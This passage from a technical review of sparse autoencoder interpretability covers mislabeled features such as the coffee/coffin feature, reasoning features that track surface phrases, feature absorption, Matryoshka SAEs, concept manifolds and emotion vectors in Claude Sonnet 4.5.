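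Other features failed when the researchers used the same word in a different sense. One feature in layer 18 is labeled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences". It fires on exposure to loud noise and to new ideas, as it should, but also on a photographer's choice of exposure. Steering the feature also affected the photographic sense. With the feature turned down, the model completed a sentence about camera settings with "way a picture looks" instead of "exposure".

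Ronge and colleagues leave open whether this feature combines several concepts or simply has a poor label. A feature that responds to the English word "exposure" in any sense would fit all their observations. Testing the feature on translated text could help settle this, because German, for example, has a separate word for photographic exposure (*Belichtung*).

The feature that gave the paper its title is in layer 29 and is labeled "references to coffee". It fires on the token "coff", in "coffins" as well as in "coffeeshop". Given a sentence about five people at a funeral, the unmodified model wrote that they lowered the coffin into the grave. With the feature strongly turned down, the model still described the burial but without the word "coffin", writing that they lowered a "casket" into the ground.

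The label may be even less accurate than this suggests. The paper's main text describes the feature as firing on coffee terms and on "coff" more generally, but an appendix reports that it does not fire on the coffee terms in the café passage, where "coffee" is a single token. Turning the feature up makes the model write about coffee, but at the highest strength the output breaks down into repetitions of "Coffe". Since layer 29 is close to the end of the model, the feature may have more to do with spelling the next word than with the text's topic.

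Automatic labels sometimes reflect such coincidences. A layer 1 feature in the same set of dictionaries is labelled "words and phrases related to coffee and coffins".

A third feature, labeled "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts", shows how a steering test can mislead. Asked for a country in North Africa, the unmodified model named Algeria, and with the feature turned up it named Morocco. That result fits the label, but the feature also fires on "morsel" and "morals". When Ronge and colleagues turned it up after the words "My day starts", the model wrote about mornings and never mentioned Morocco. The first prompt could not reveal the problem because Morocco was the natural "mor" word for the answer.

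### Similar labels, different features

Ronge and colleagues found over 150 features with "coffee" in their labels across the 32 layers, five of them in layer 18. To test whether the labels distinguish these five, they chose ten terms to fit each label. The terms for "references to cafes and coffee culture", for example, included "Barista" and "Latte art". If the labels were informative, each set of terms should have activated its own feature most.

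This happened for only two of the five sets. The terms for coffee's cultural significance, such as "Espresso diplomacy", activated the general coffee feature almost four times as much as the feature they were meant for. The café feature did respond most to its own terms, so the labels have some value, but a reader couldn't use them to choose the right feature for a given purpose. The test put one of the five features, "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", at a disadvantage because it used isolated terms and this feature depends heavily on context.

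Even identical labels don't guarantee identical behaviour. Three features, in layers 6, 19 and 29, are all called "references to coffee". Turning each one up changed the continuation of "My favorite drink is" as follows:

| Steering strength | Layer 6 | Layer 19 | Layer 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Margarita, with coffee in passing | Margarita | Margarita |
| 5 | Broken text, mostly "coffee" | Coffee | Margarita |
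| 10 | Broken text | Coffee | Coffee |
| 30 | Broken text | Broken text | Coffee |

Activation scale probably explains some of this difference. Ronge and colleagues observed that coffee features reach higher activations in deeper layers, so the same steering strength may be a large change in layer 6 and a small one in layer 29. The layer 29 feature is also the one that fires on coffins, which the table doesn't show.

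### Context and spurious activations

The three labels don't show how each feature depends on context. The drinks feature's label names typical examples but misses what they have in common. The feature fires on what follows "cup of" or "drank", including "poison" in "cup of poison" and "We drank poison", but not on "coffee" alone. "Something that somebody drinks" would be a better description. A feature in layer 17 depends on context more predictably, firing on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa". The general coffee feature in layer 18 hardly depends on context and fires on "coffee" even in the middle of gibberish.

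Some features have labels that can't explain their activations. Ronge and colleagues list six features that are active on more than 90% of tokens. One, labeled as discussions of climate change, is active on 96.67%. Such a feature may still have top-activating examples about climate change, but the label then describes only a tiny part of its activity. Readers can spot these features easily because dictionary entries usually give each feature's density.

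Another group of features fires far more strongly on the marker that opens every text than on any ordinary token. A feature for "monetary values and financial information" reaches an activation of 156 on that marker. Steering with it still affected financial language, although the model behaved somewhat more erratically than with other features.

### How far the coffee examples go

Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test a representative sample. They argue that even a few easily found failures are a cause for concern if the method is to be used where safety is critical. This is a fair argument against trusting labels without checking them, but it doesn't establish what share of labels are wrong. A reader who picks an arbitrary feature from Llama Scope still doesn't know whether it will behave like the layer 18 coffee feature or like the one that fires on coffins.

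Some of the paper's steering results are also weaker than they look. Turning up a tennis feature slightly changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and the answer became tennis only at twice that strength. Turning up a pigeon feature made the model name the American robin as an example of a bird. The paper shows one continuation for each setting, produced with some randomness and a fixed seed. Slight steering in any direction can change such a continuation, so the switch to soccer may have little to do with tennis. The robin result is harder to dismiss because it appeared at three different strengths.

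The dictionaries are also about a thousand times smaller than Anthropic's largest one. A larger dictionary might have separate features for coffee and coffins, or for the different senses of "exposure".

### Testing features for reasoning

Reasoning is a harder case than coffee because there is no short list of words for it. But step-by-step reasoning contains typical phrases, such as "wait", "let's break down" and "I need to figure out". Several earlier studies looked for reasoning features by comparing step-by-step solutions with other text and picking the features whose activity differed most. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether features picked this way follow the reasoning or the phrases.

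They first selected candidates by the same method. The reasoning texts came from two collections, one of difficult mathematics problems with worked solutions and one of general questions with written-out reasoning. Ordinary web text served as the comparison. From each source they took 1,000 texts, cut to 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each text. They then ranked the features by Cohen's $d$, a standard measure of the difference between two groups:

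$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_{\text{web}}}{s}.$$

Here $\bar{a}$ is the average of these highest activations in each group and $s$ is their pooled standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The 100 top-ranked features averaged between 0.68 and 1.04, depending on the model, layer and collection, so they did separate reasoning texts from web texts.

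But the two collections produced largely different candidates. In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the 100 features selected with one collection were also selected with the other. Features that track reasoning in general should have appeared in both lists.

For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues then found the tokens on which it was most active in the reasoning texts. They inserted a few of these tokens, typically three, into 64-token web texts and compared 500 altered texts with 500 unaltered ones. They tried eight ways of inserting the tokens, such as placing them at the start or scattering them through the text, and classified each feature by the largest effect.

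In the 14 main combinations of model, layer and collection, between 45% and 90% of the candidates became significantly more active. This range includes small effects. Adding up the results for all 1,400 candidates gives a more detailed picture:

| Effect of the inserted words | Candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Large ($d$ of 0.8 or more) | 614 | 44% |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 167 | 12% |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 255 | 18% |
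| Negligible | 364 | 26% |

The result depends on the model. In two older Gemma 2 models, only 1% to 8% of candidates had large effects, and about half had no appreciable effect.

Inserting a few words can raise a feature's activity without matching the effect of a whole reasoning text. For one layer of Gemma 3 12B, Ma and colleagues report a mean activation of 417 on web text, 550 after inserting three words and 558 on reasoning text, so the insertion closed 94% of the gap. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so by that measure it closed only 36%. A few very active features dominate the means, and for a typical candidate in this layer, three words were not enough to match reasoning text. The rest of the gap could come from reasoning or simply from more of the same phrases.

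### Attempts to falsify the remaining candidates

Ma and colleagues then examined 248 candidates that the inserted words had not affected, up to 20 from each combination. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, looked at where each feature was active and proposed an explanation. It then wrote texts that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature if the explanation was right. It also reworded the reasoning texts that activated the feature most, keeping their content.

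A text without reasoning counted against the feature if it produced more than half of the highest activation on reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted against it if it produced less than 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds, with five new texts of each kind per round, and could stop once three of each kind had counted against the feature. At the end, it judged whether the feature was a genuine reasoning feature.

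None of the 248 candidates passed, and neither did any of 117 from three other models. One feature in Gemma 3 4B fired where a model worked out how to share 17 candies between two children. The feature responded to first-person planning phrases such as "I need to figure out" and "I should". It also fired on instructions for assembling a bookshelf, but not on the candy problem when Gemini rewrote it in an impersonal style. Another feature responded to words such as "separately" and "individually", and fired on advice about packing china.

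Zero out of 248 is a striking result, but the test was strict and some of the counterexamples are debatable. In the bookshelf text, the narrator needs to work out which board goes at the bottom and looks for pre-drilled holes near the edge, which many people would call practical reasoning. The study also has no comparison group of features that clearly track their concept. Anthropic's brain sciences feature, for example, missed most of the neuroscience in ordinary text, so it might well have failed a similar test. The paraphrases are stronger evidence, because a feature for sharing out candies by division should not depend on whether the text says "I".

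Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 12B with its three top-ranked features, each at twice its maximum activation, and tested the model on competition mathematics (AIME) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA):

| Share of correct answers | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| First feature turned up | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| Second feature turned up | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Third feature turned up | 26.7% | 33.3% |

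The paper's abstract calls these changes minimal, but a drop of 24 percentage points is not minimal. The features affect the output, but amplifying them did not improve reasoning. Steering at this strength can damage a model whatever the direction represents, so the drops are little evidence of what the features represent. An improvement would also have been ambiguous, because turning up a feature for the word "wait" could make the model write "wait" more often and then recheck its work, even if the feature represents only the word.

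### Why sparse training may favour words

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect this outcome. Suppose that the model's activation vector during reasoning has two parts:

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}.$$

The first part is a recurring cue, such as the word "wait", which always points in the same direction $\mathbf{v}_1$. The second is everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, spread evenly at random over $m$ other directions. Even if the autoencoder has a feature for each of these directions, the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ reduces each feature's strength by $\lambda/2$ and sets any strength smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero.

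If $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, each strength falls by 0.2, so the cue keeps a strength of 0.8. If the varying part is spread over 100 directions, its typical strength in each is 0.1, and most of these strengths become zero. Ma and colleagues derive a bound under which at most 5.4% of the varying part's energy (its squared length) survives on average. With 400 directions, the bound is below 0.01%.

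The autoencoder therefore keeps the word and loses most of the rest, although both were present in the model. This argument holds only if reasoning has no stable direction apart from the cue. If it had one, the autoencoder could keep that direction just as easily. Ma and colleagues present the model as motivation for their experiments, and it can't show on its own that reasoning features don't exist.

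### Can a word-triggered feature carry part of a concept?

One reply is that text conveys concepts through words, so a feature that responds to words may still carry part of a concept. Ma and colleagues accept a version of this, saying that their results don't rule out features that mix a verbal cue with some aspect of reasoning, or reasoning that is spread over many features.

The layer 18 coffee feature supports the reply. It fires on "coffee" in gibberish, as a word detector would, but it also fires on the German and Japanese words for coffee. Dependence on words is therefore not enough to disqualify a feature. It is more informative to test a feature on the same word in a different sense, which checks specificity, and on the same meaning in different words, which checks sensitivity. The "exposure" feature fails the first test, and the planning feature fails the second.

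There is also some evidence that meaning is spread over many features. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, an informal study on the forum LessWrong, compared short texts that express the same content in different forms, such as "8-3", "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight". For each form, it identified the five features most specific to that kind of text in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 9B. On average, two forms of the same topic shared only one or two of these features, and about a third of the pairs shared none. But when the study compared the activations of all features together, texts on the same topic were clearly more alike than texts on different topics (in GPT-2, about 0.5 against 0.14 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1). The author reports only moderate confidence in the method, and the texts are very short, but the results are consistent with single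 features following the form of a text while the whole set also reflects its topic.

The reply is therefore a better defense of the dictionary than of the label. A feature for "I need to figure out" may well contribute to how a model plans, and might interest someone studying planning. But if they trusted the label "reasoning" and used the feature to find where a model reasons, they would pick up furniture instructions and miss a calculation written in the third person.

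## First letters and Einstein: how a dictionary splits, merges and hides concepts

Rare concepts often have no feature of their own, as the missing London boroughs showed. A common concept can lack one too, even when the model represents it clearly. This happens because rebuilding an activation vector from one feature per concept doesn't always give the lowest sparsity penalty. Sadness, for example, might appear in a dictionary only inside features for sad children, sad songs and sad endings.

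### Why combined features are cheap

A small calculation illustrates the incentive. It uses invented numbers, not measurements. Suppose a model represents "sad" and "child" by two directions $\mathbf{s}$ and $\mathbf{c}$, which have length one and are at right angles, and that the activation vector for a text about a sad child is their sum. A dictionary can rebuild this vector with two standalone features or with one combined feature:

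$$\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{c} \;=\; 1\cdot\mathbf{s} + 1\cdot\mathbf{c} \;=\; \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{c}}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The two standalone features have a total strength of 1 + 1 = 2, while the combined feature has a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, but the combined feature lowers the sparsity penalty by 29%. In a TopK SAE, the combined feature uses one of the $k$ places instead of two.

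The combined feature also lowers the total activation when the two concepts differ in strength. If the sadness is half as strong as the "child" concept, the two standalone features have a total activation of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. The combined feature at 0.71, plus the "child" feature at 0.5, rebuilds the same vector with a total of 1.21. The standalone "sad" feature is then inactive on a text about a sad child.

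Combined features need more room than standalone ones. Ten emotions in 100 situations require 110 standalone features but 1,000 combined ones, which would fit in a dictionary with several thousand entries but not in one with a few hundred. Whether sadness has its own entry therefore depends partly on the dictionary's size and the weight of the sparsity penalty, both of which the researchers choose.

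Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, make the same point with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, while a larger one might have nine, including one for blue squares. They also cite Anders and colleagues (2024), who found composed features in toy models.

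A model may represent sadness as a separate concept even if its dictionary has no entry for sadness. A reader would have to check the entries for situations in which people are sad before concluding anything about the model.

### When a specific feature takes over from a general one

*Feature splitting* happens when a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. For example, Bricken and colleagues found that a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Splitting does little harm if the narrower features are easy to find and together cover everything the broad one did.

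*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a more troublesome kind of splitting, *feature absorption*, which is one cause of the low sensitivity in larger dictionaries. The general feature still looks intact, but on some inputs where it should fire, a narrower feature fires instead. Absorption arises when one concept implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S".

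Chanin and colleagues built a toy model with four true features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space, and an SAE with exactly four features of its own. When the true features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. The researchers then changed one thing, so that feature 1 could occur only with feature 0. The SAE's feature for 0 now fired only when feature 1 was absent, and its feature for 1 contributed both directions to the reconstruction. Absorption therefore doesn't require spare features in the SAE, unlike the combinations of emotions and situations.

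They also prove that absorption lowers the training loss. Let $\mathbf{f}_1$ be the general direction and $\mathbf{f}_2$ the specific one, and let $\delta$ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The specific feature contributes $\mathbf{f}_2 + \delta\mathbf{f}_1$ to the reconstruction. When both concepts are present, the general feature has strength $1-\delta$ and the specific one has strength 1, so the rebuilt vector is

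$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{f}_1 + (\mathbf{f}_2 + \delta\mathbf{f}_1) = \mathbf{f}_1 + \mathbf{f}_2.$$

This is correct for every value of $\delta$, but the total strength falls from 2 to $2-\delta$. If $p_{11}$ is the probability that both concepts are present and $p_{10}$ the probability that only the general one is, the average sparsity cost is

$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}.$$

In the toy model, the general concept occurs 25% of the time and the specific one 5% of the time, so $p_{11}=0.05$ and $p_{10}=0.20$. Full absorption lowers the average penalty from 0.30 to 0.25. The proof leaves out the length of the decoder vectors, which Templeton and colleagues include in their penalty. With their version, absorption lowers the penalty on texts with both concepts from 2 to 1.41 instead of 1, so the incentive to absorb is weaker but still present.

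Absorption can also be partial. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the general concept vary, its feature sometimes stayed weakly active alongside the specific one:

| Strength of general concept | Strength of specific concept | Activation of the general feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 |

The general concept is fully present in the second row, but its feature is barely active. A weak activation in a published dictionary may therefore mean that a second feature is carrying most of the concept, which is not among the explanations Templeton and colleagues considered.

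### The first-letter study

To look for absorption in real language models, Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a word, a concept with answers they could check automatically. They gave the model a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and had it complete the same sentence for another word. They took the activations at that word's token, mostly from Gemma 2 2B, and studied the public Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 features.

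For each letter, they trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that looks for one direction separating words that start with that letter from all other words. They picked the dictionary feature whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. No dictionary matched the probes. The letter features tended to have high specificity and low sensitivity in dictionaries with few active features per token, and the reverse was true in dictionaries with many.

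One feature in layer 3 looks like a good detector of words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fires on most such words but not on "short", although a probe for S classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. A feature for variants of "short" fires instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the first feature's. But it is about five times as active on "short" as the first feature is on other words, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

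To test whether the model uses this contribution, the researchers removed the "short" feature while the model was spelling the word. This reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other feature. They then took the S direction out of the "short" feature and repeated the test. Removing the feature no longer had an effect, so it was the S direction that had helped the model spell the word.

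Chanin and colleagues turned this procedure into a measurement:

1. Find the main features for a letter. There may be more than one, because in layer 0, for example, one feature responds to lowercase "l" and another to capital "L". An additional feature counts if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the words on which all the main features are inactive but the probe is right.
3. For each of these words, find the feature whose removal most reduces the preference for the correct letter.
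4. Count the word as a case of absorption if this feature's direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0 (measured in logits).

The *absorption rate* is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe correctly classifies as starting with the letter. It was higher in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token. Absorption occurred in every dictionary the researchers tested, including hundreds of public ones and some they trained on small Qwen and Llama models.

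The true absorption rate is probably higher than measured. The method misses words where several features share the absorbed content and words where the main feature is still weakly active. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to another token.

First letters are an unusual concept because a word either starts with S or doesn't, and every word that starts with S is a narrower concept that implies it. But many other concepts also have narrower ones that imply them. Grief implies sadness, for instance, so a "sadness" feature might be inactive on grief for the same reason that the S feature is inactive on "short". The study doesn't measure how often this happens with concepts like sadness.

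A probe can help check the claim that a model has no feature for X. If the probe detects X where no feature labelled X is active, the concept is in the activations and only the dictionary entry is missing. A probe may also find information that the model never uses, so the removal test is needed as well.

### SAEBench and Matryoshka dictionaries

Other researchers have since adapted the first-letter test into a standard benchmark. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared more than 200 SAEs of seven types on eight measures, including absorption. Their version of the test doesn't remove features, so it works at every layer. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) explain the method in a blog post on an earlier version of *SAEBench*. When the main features miss a word that the probe gets right, they look for another active feature that points slightly in the probe's direction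 and supplies at least 40% of the activation's component along that direction. The 2025 version also counts partial absorption and cases where several features share the absorbed content.

The blog post gives the example of a feature that fires on 95% of words starting with S and misses an arbitrary 5%. These figures are illustrative, not measured.

As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, absorption got worse in nearly all types of SAE, though it was lower when more features were active. Automated interpretability scores generally rose with dictionary size. The entries in a larger dictionary may therefore look more convincing while more of them have unexplained gaps. This fits the fall in sensitivity that Tian and colleagues measured.

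In an earlier version of the benchmark, SAEs with the plain ReLU seemed to have less absorption than other types. After the team improved the training of these SAEs, they had the most absorption. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the earlier result to the many dead features in those SAEs. A low absorption score can be a sign of a poor dictionary, so it needs to be read alongside other measures.

The exception to the trend was the *Matryoshka SAE*, named after Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several dictionaries of increasing size inside one another. Each consists of the first $m_j$ features of the full list and has to rebuild the activation vector without the features that come after them. The training loss adds up the reconstruction errors at all sizes:

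$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_j \lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(j)}\rVert_2^2,$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(j)}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m_j$ features. (The full method also limits the number of active features.)

The "short" example shows why this should reduce absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the "starts with S" feature but not the "short" feature. If the S feature is inactive on "short", the smallest dictionary reconstructs neither direction, and its squared error is 2. If the S feature is active, the error is 1. The S feature's inactivity therefore adds 1 to the loss here, whereas in an ordinary SAE it could stay inactive without increasing the reconstruction error.

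In a toy model based on that of Chanin and colleagues, an ordinary SAE's general feature did not activate when a specific feature was active, and the Matryoshka SAE avoided this problem. But the explanation depends on the early features being the general ones. *HiPACE* (2026), a theoretical and experimental study of absorption, derives a shift in when absorption is advantageous, but only by also assuming that the first feature aligns with the general concept.

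On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs scored best on five of the eight measures, including absorption, when a typical number of features was active. On average, their absorption got only slightly worse as the dictionary grew. They rebuilt the activations somewhat less accurately than the best of the other SAE types, and their advantage often disappeared when more than 200 features were active per token. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the nested design doesn't guarantee the same features in every training run.

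A later audit weakens part of this result. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested six of the benchmark's measures and recommends abandoning two, both among the five on which Matryoshka SAEs did best. Those two measure how cleanly one can remove a concept by deleting a few features, and in some settings their scores fell as an SAE received more training. Chanin, who also led the first-letter study, did not audit the absorption measure, because it diagnoses one specific failure and isn't meant to rate overall quality. The audit therefore doesn't weaken the finding that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, though the evidence for that finding comes largely from first letters.

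A missing or patchy feature for a general concept is therefore weaker evidence about the model when the dictionary comes from a large ordinary SAE than when it comes from a Matryoshka SAE.

### Taking Einstein apart

Leask and colleagues asked whether the features in a large dictionary are basic units or combinations of simpler ones. They trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of an SAE for GPT-2, instead of on the model's activations. This *meta-SAE* had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction.

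The feature for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-features for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The meta-features for rugby included sports, references to Ireland and words starting with R, among other things. Those for Android, the operating system, included mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. The Einstein and rugby features both include a first-letter meta-feature, as one would expect if they had absorbed first letters, but Leask and colleagues did not test for absorption here.

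To check the decompositions, they showed GPT-4o mini the descriptions of a feature's meta-features and asked it to pick the matching feature from five. It was right for 73% of 1,000 features, where guessing would give 20%. This is good evidence that the decompositions reflect what the features are about, but the test was fairly easy because the four wrong answers were random features, so a rough idea of the topic was often enough. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The unexplained 45% may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists.

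Leask and colleagues also compared dictionaries of different sizes by moving features from a larger one into a smaller one, which they call *stitching*. A feature that improves the smaller dictionary's reconstruction contains information that dictionary lacked. If a feature makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so they used the cosine similarity between feature directions as a shortcut. In GPT-2, features whose similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to contain new information.

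By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in one dictionary had no counterpart in a dictionary half its size. One of them fires on "make sure". Where it was active, reconstruction error was higher than elsewhere by 0.59 in the smaller dictionary and by 0.29 in the larger one. Other features in larger dictionaries each resembled several features of the smaller one, which suggests that they combined those features. The meta-features also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of about the same size.

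A small dictionary can therefore lack an entry for a concept because it has lost the information, and a large one can lack an entry because the concept is split among narrower features. "German" might have its own entry in the small dictionary but appear in the large one only as part of the Einstein feature and many others. The "make sure" comparison suggests a way to tell these cases apart. If the reconstruction is unusually poor wherever a concept occurs, the dictionary has probably lost it. Otherwise, the concept is more likely to be hidden in other entries.

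Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of basic features, and recommend trying several sizes. They studied only GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, using dictionaries smaller than Anthropic's, but the incentive to combine features remains in larger ones.

### Features that switch off when a prompt grows

If features were independent labels for a text's contents, adding a word would add features and remove none. *Beyond a Bag of Features* tests this with adjectives. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so every feature active on "shovel" in "This is a shovel" should stay active on that word in "This is a yellow shovel". The study used 200 nouns with up to five adjectives each, and models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

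Typically, 20% to 60% of the features active on a noun alone were inactive on the same noun when it appeared with adjectives. The share rose with the number of adjectives and often with layer depth. On the study's artificial data, large enough dictionaries had mostly avoided such losses.

Absorption could explain part of the loss, since a feature for yellow tools might fire in place of one for tools. But *Beyond a Bag of Features* found broadly similar losses in Matryoshka SAEs, which should have less absorption. Interference between overlapping directions is also unlikely to account for all of the loss, according to the study.

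Some of the lost features had been active earlier in the model's computation. In middle layers of the smallest model, about 60% had been, mostly on the noun itself. When these features became inactive, their input was usually close to zero, not strongly negative, so the model seems to have stopped representing their content at that point rather than suppressing it.

The loss may be smaller than it looks, for two reasons. The count gives equal weight to barely active and strongly active features, and weak activations are the easiest to lose. Some features may also respond to a noun directly after "a", in which case they should switch off when an adjective comes between the two. The lost features had slightly lower interpretability scores than the ones that stayed, which is consistent with the idea that they are harder to describe as properties of a shovel.

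Testing one phrase is not enough to show that a concept has no feature. A feature for shovels may be inactive on "yellow shovel" but active on "shovel", or active on the same word a few layers earlier.

### Concepts that form a range

So far, each concept has had one direction, but a model may represent concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature, age and colour, as a curve or a surface. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call such a shape a *manifold*. They put different values of one concept into a fixed sentence and recorded the activations in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. The activations for similar values lay close together on smooth curved shapes. Moving the activations gradually from the typical position of Wednesday to that of Thursday changed the model's predictions gradually, so the shape affects what the model does.

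An SAE can represent such a shape in two ways. In *capture*, a small fixed group of features spans the space that contains the whole shape, and the strengths of these features together give the position on it. In *tiling*, each feature covers one stretch of the shape. For example, one feature might fire on freezing temperatures and another on mild ones.

The sparsity penalty can favour tiling. Suppose the weekdays lie on a circle with a radius of one. Capturing the circle along two axes takes four features, because activations can't be negative. A day halfway between two axes needs two of these features at 0.71 each, for a total of 1.41, while a feature pointing directly at that day needs an activation of only 1. Tiling lowers the penalty for the same reason as in the sad child example, but it requires one feature per day.

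Bhalla and colleagues tested dictionaries of 512 features on artificial data made from known shapes. Capture worked best when about four features were active at a time. With fewer, the same features represented pieces of unrelated shapes. With many more, several redundant features fired at each point and became less specific, an effect they call *dilution*. In real models, they found a fragmented mixture of capture and tiling.

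A reader might search a dictionary for "temperature" and find only narrow or puzzling entries. Even if each feature were labeled correctly, the labels wouldn't show that the features belong together. On the artificial data, Bhalla and colleagues could recover the groups by looking at which features tended to fire together or exclude one another. They consider this approach less reliable in language models, where many features respond to more than one thing. Emotions also vary by degree, so an emotion without its own entry may be part of such a range.

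### Words bound to their roles

A list of concepts also leaves out how they relate. "The actor will see the chef" and "The chef will see the actor" contain the same concepts, but a model has to distinguish them. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, test an older proposal that a model combines each word (the *filler*) with its position in the sentence (the *role*). Under this proposal, the model multiplies the word's vector by the position's vector to get a grid of numbers, called a tensor product, and then adds up the grids for all the words.

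Two-number vectors are enough to show how this works. Let "actor" be (1, 0) and "chef" (0, 1), and let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the two sentences become

$$\text{actor sees chef: }\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{chef sees actor: }\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row belongs to a word and each column to a role. Multiplying the first grid by the subject vector gives (1, 0), the actor, and multiplying the second by it gives (0, 1), the chef. We can therefore tell who did what, which would be impossible if the model only added the vectors for "actor" and "chef".

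Zhang and McCoy fitted this scheme to sentences with 77 occupations and five verbs. It explained more than 90% of the variance in three models built to represent whole sentences, and more than 60% in three language models (Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B). They report that SAEs constructed from the fitted scheme perform about as well as standard ones.

The fit supports the view that these models represent words together with their roles, but it is weaker evidence for the multiplication. A scheme with an unrelated direction for each word-role pair might fit such simple sentences about as well. Zhang and McCoy object that natural language would require far too many such directions. The evidence is also limited because they specified the roles by hand and used sentences that all had the same structure.

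In the small example, the vectors for "actor as subject" and "actor as object" share no nonzero entries, so they are at right angles. A single "actor" feature could respond to both, but it couldn't reconstruct either accurately because it wouldn't capture the actor's role. A dictionary would do better with a separate feature for each role. Someone who tested the subject feature only on sentences with actors as subjects might label it "actor", see that it doesn't activate on "The chef will see the actor", and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent the actor there.

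## Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A feature dictionary might have no general entry for sadness, only entries for narrower concepts such as sad children and sad songs. Researchers can instead choose an emotion first and build a concept vector for it. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did this for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their results bear on whether a model represents sadness in general or only in particular circumstances.

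### One vector from 1,200 stories

For each emotion word, Claude wrote twelve one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, such as a delayed flight or a neighbour who wants to install a fence. That makes 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in total. Claude was told not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey the emotion through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue and thoughts. In one story for "desperate", a man whose rent cheque has bounced takes his headphones to a pawn shop.

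Sofroniew and colleagues then ran the stories through the model and averaged the residual stream over each story's tokens, starting with the 50th, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If $\bar{\mathbf{h}}_e$ is the average over all stories for emotion $e$, the vector for that emotion is

$$\mathbf{v}_e = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'}\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{e'}.$$

The second term is the mean across all 171 emotions. Every emotion has the same 100 topics, so subtracting this mean removes the topic content that the emotions share. Delayed flights, for example, occur as often under "calm" as under "sad".

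However, the design balances only the premise of each story, not the events Claude added. The topic of the pawn shop story is someone finding their grandmother's engagement ring, and Claude invented the bounced cheque. If desperate characters are often short of money, the "desperate" vector will represent money trouble as well as desperation.

Finally, the researchers recorded activations on dialogues without emotional content and found the directions of greatest variation, keeping enough to cover 50% of the variance. They removed these directions from each emotion vector. This reduced fluctuations from token to token, but the qualitative findings were the same without this step. Most of the results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

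An emotion vector gives every token a positive or negative value, whereas an SAE feature is exactly zero on most tokens. The vector's specificity and sensitivity therefore depend on a cutoff the user must choose.

### Texts that never name the emotion

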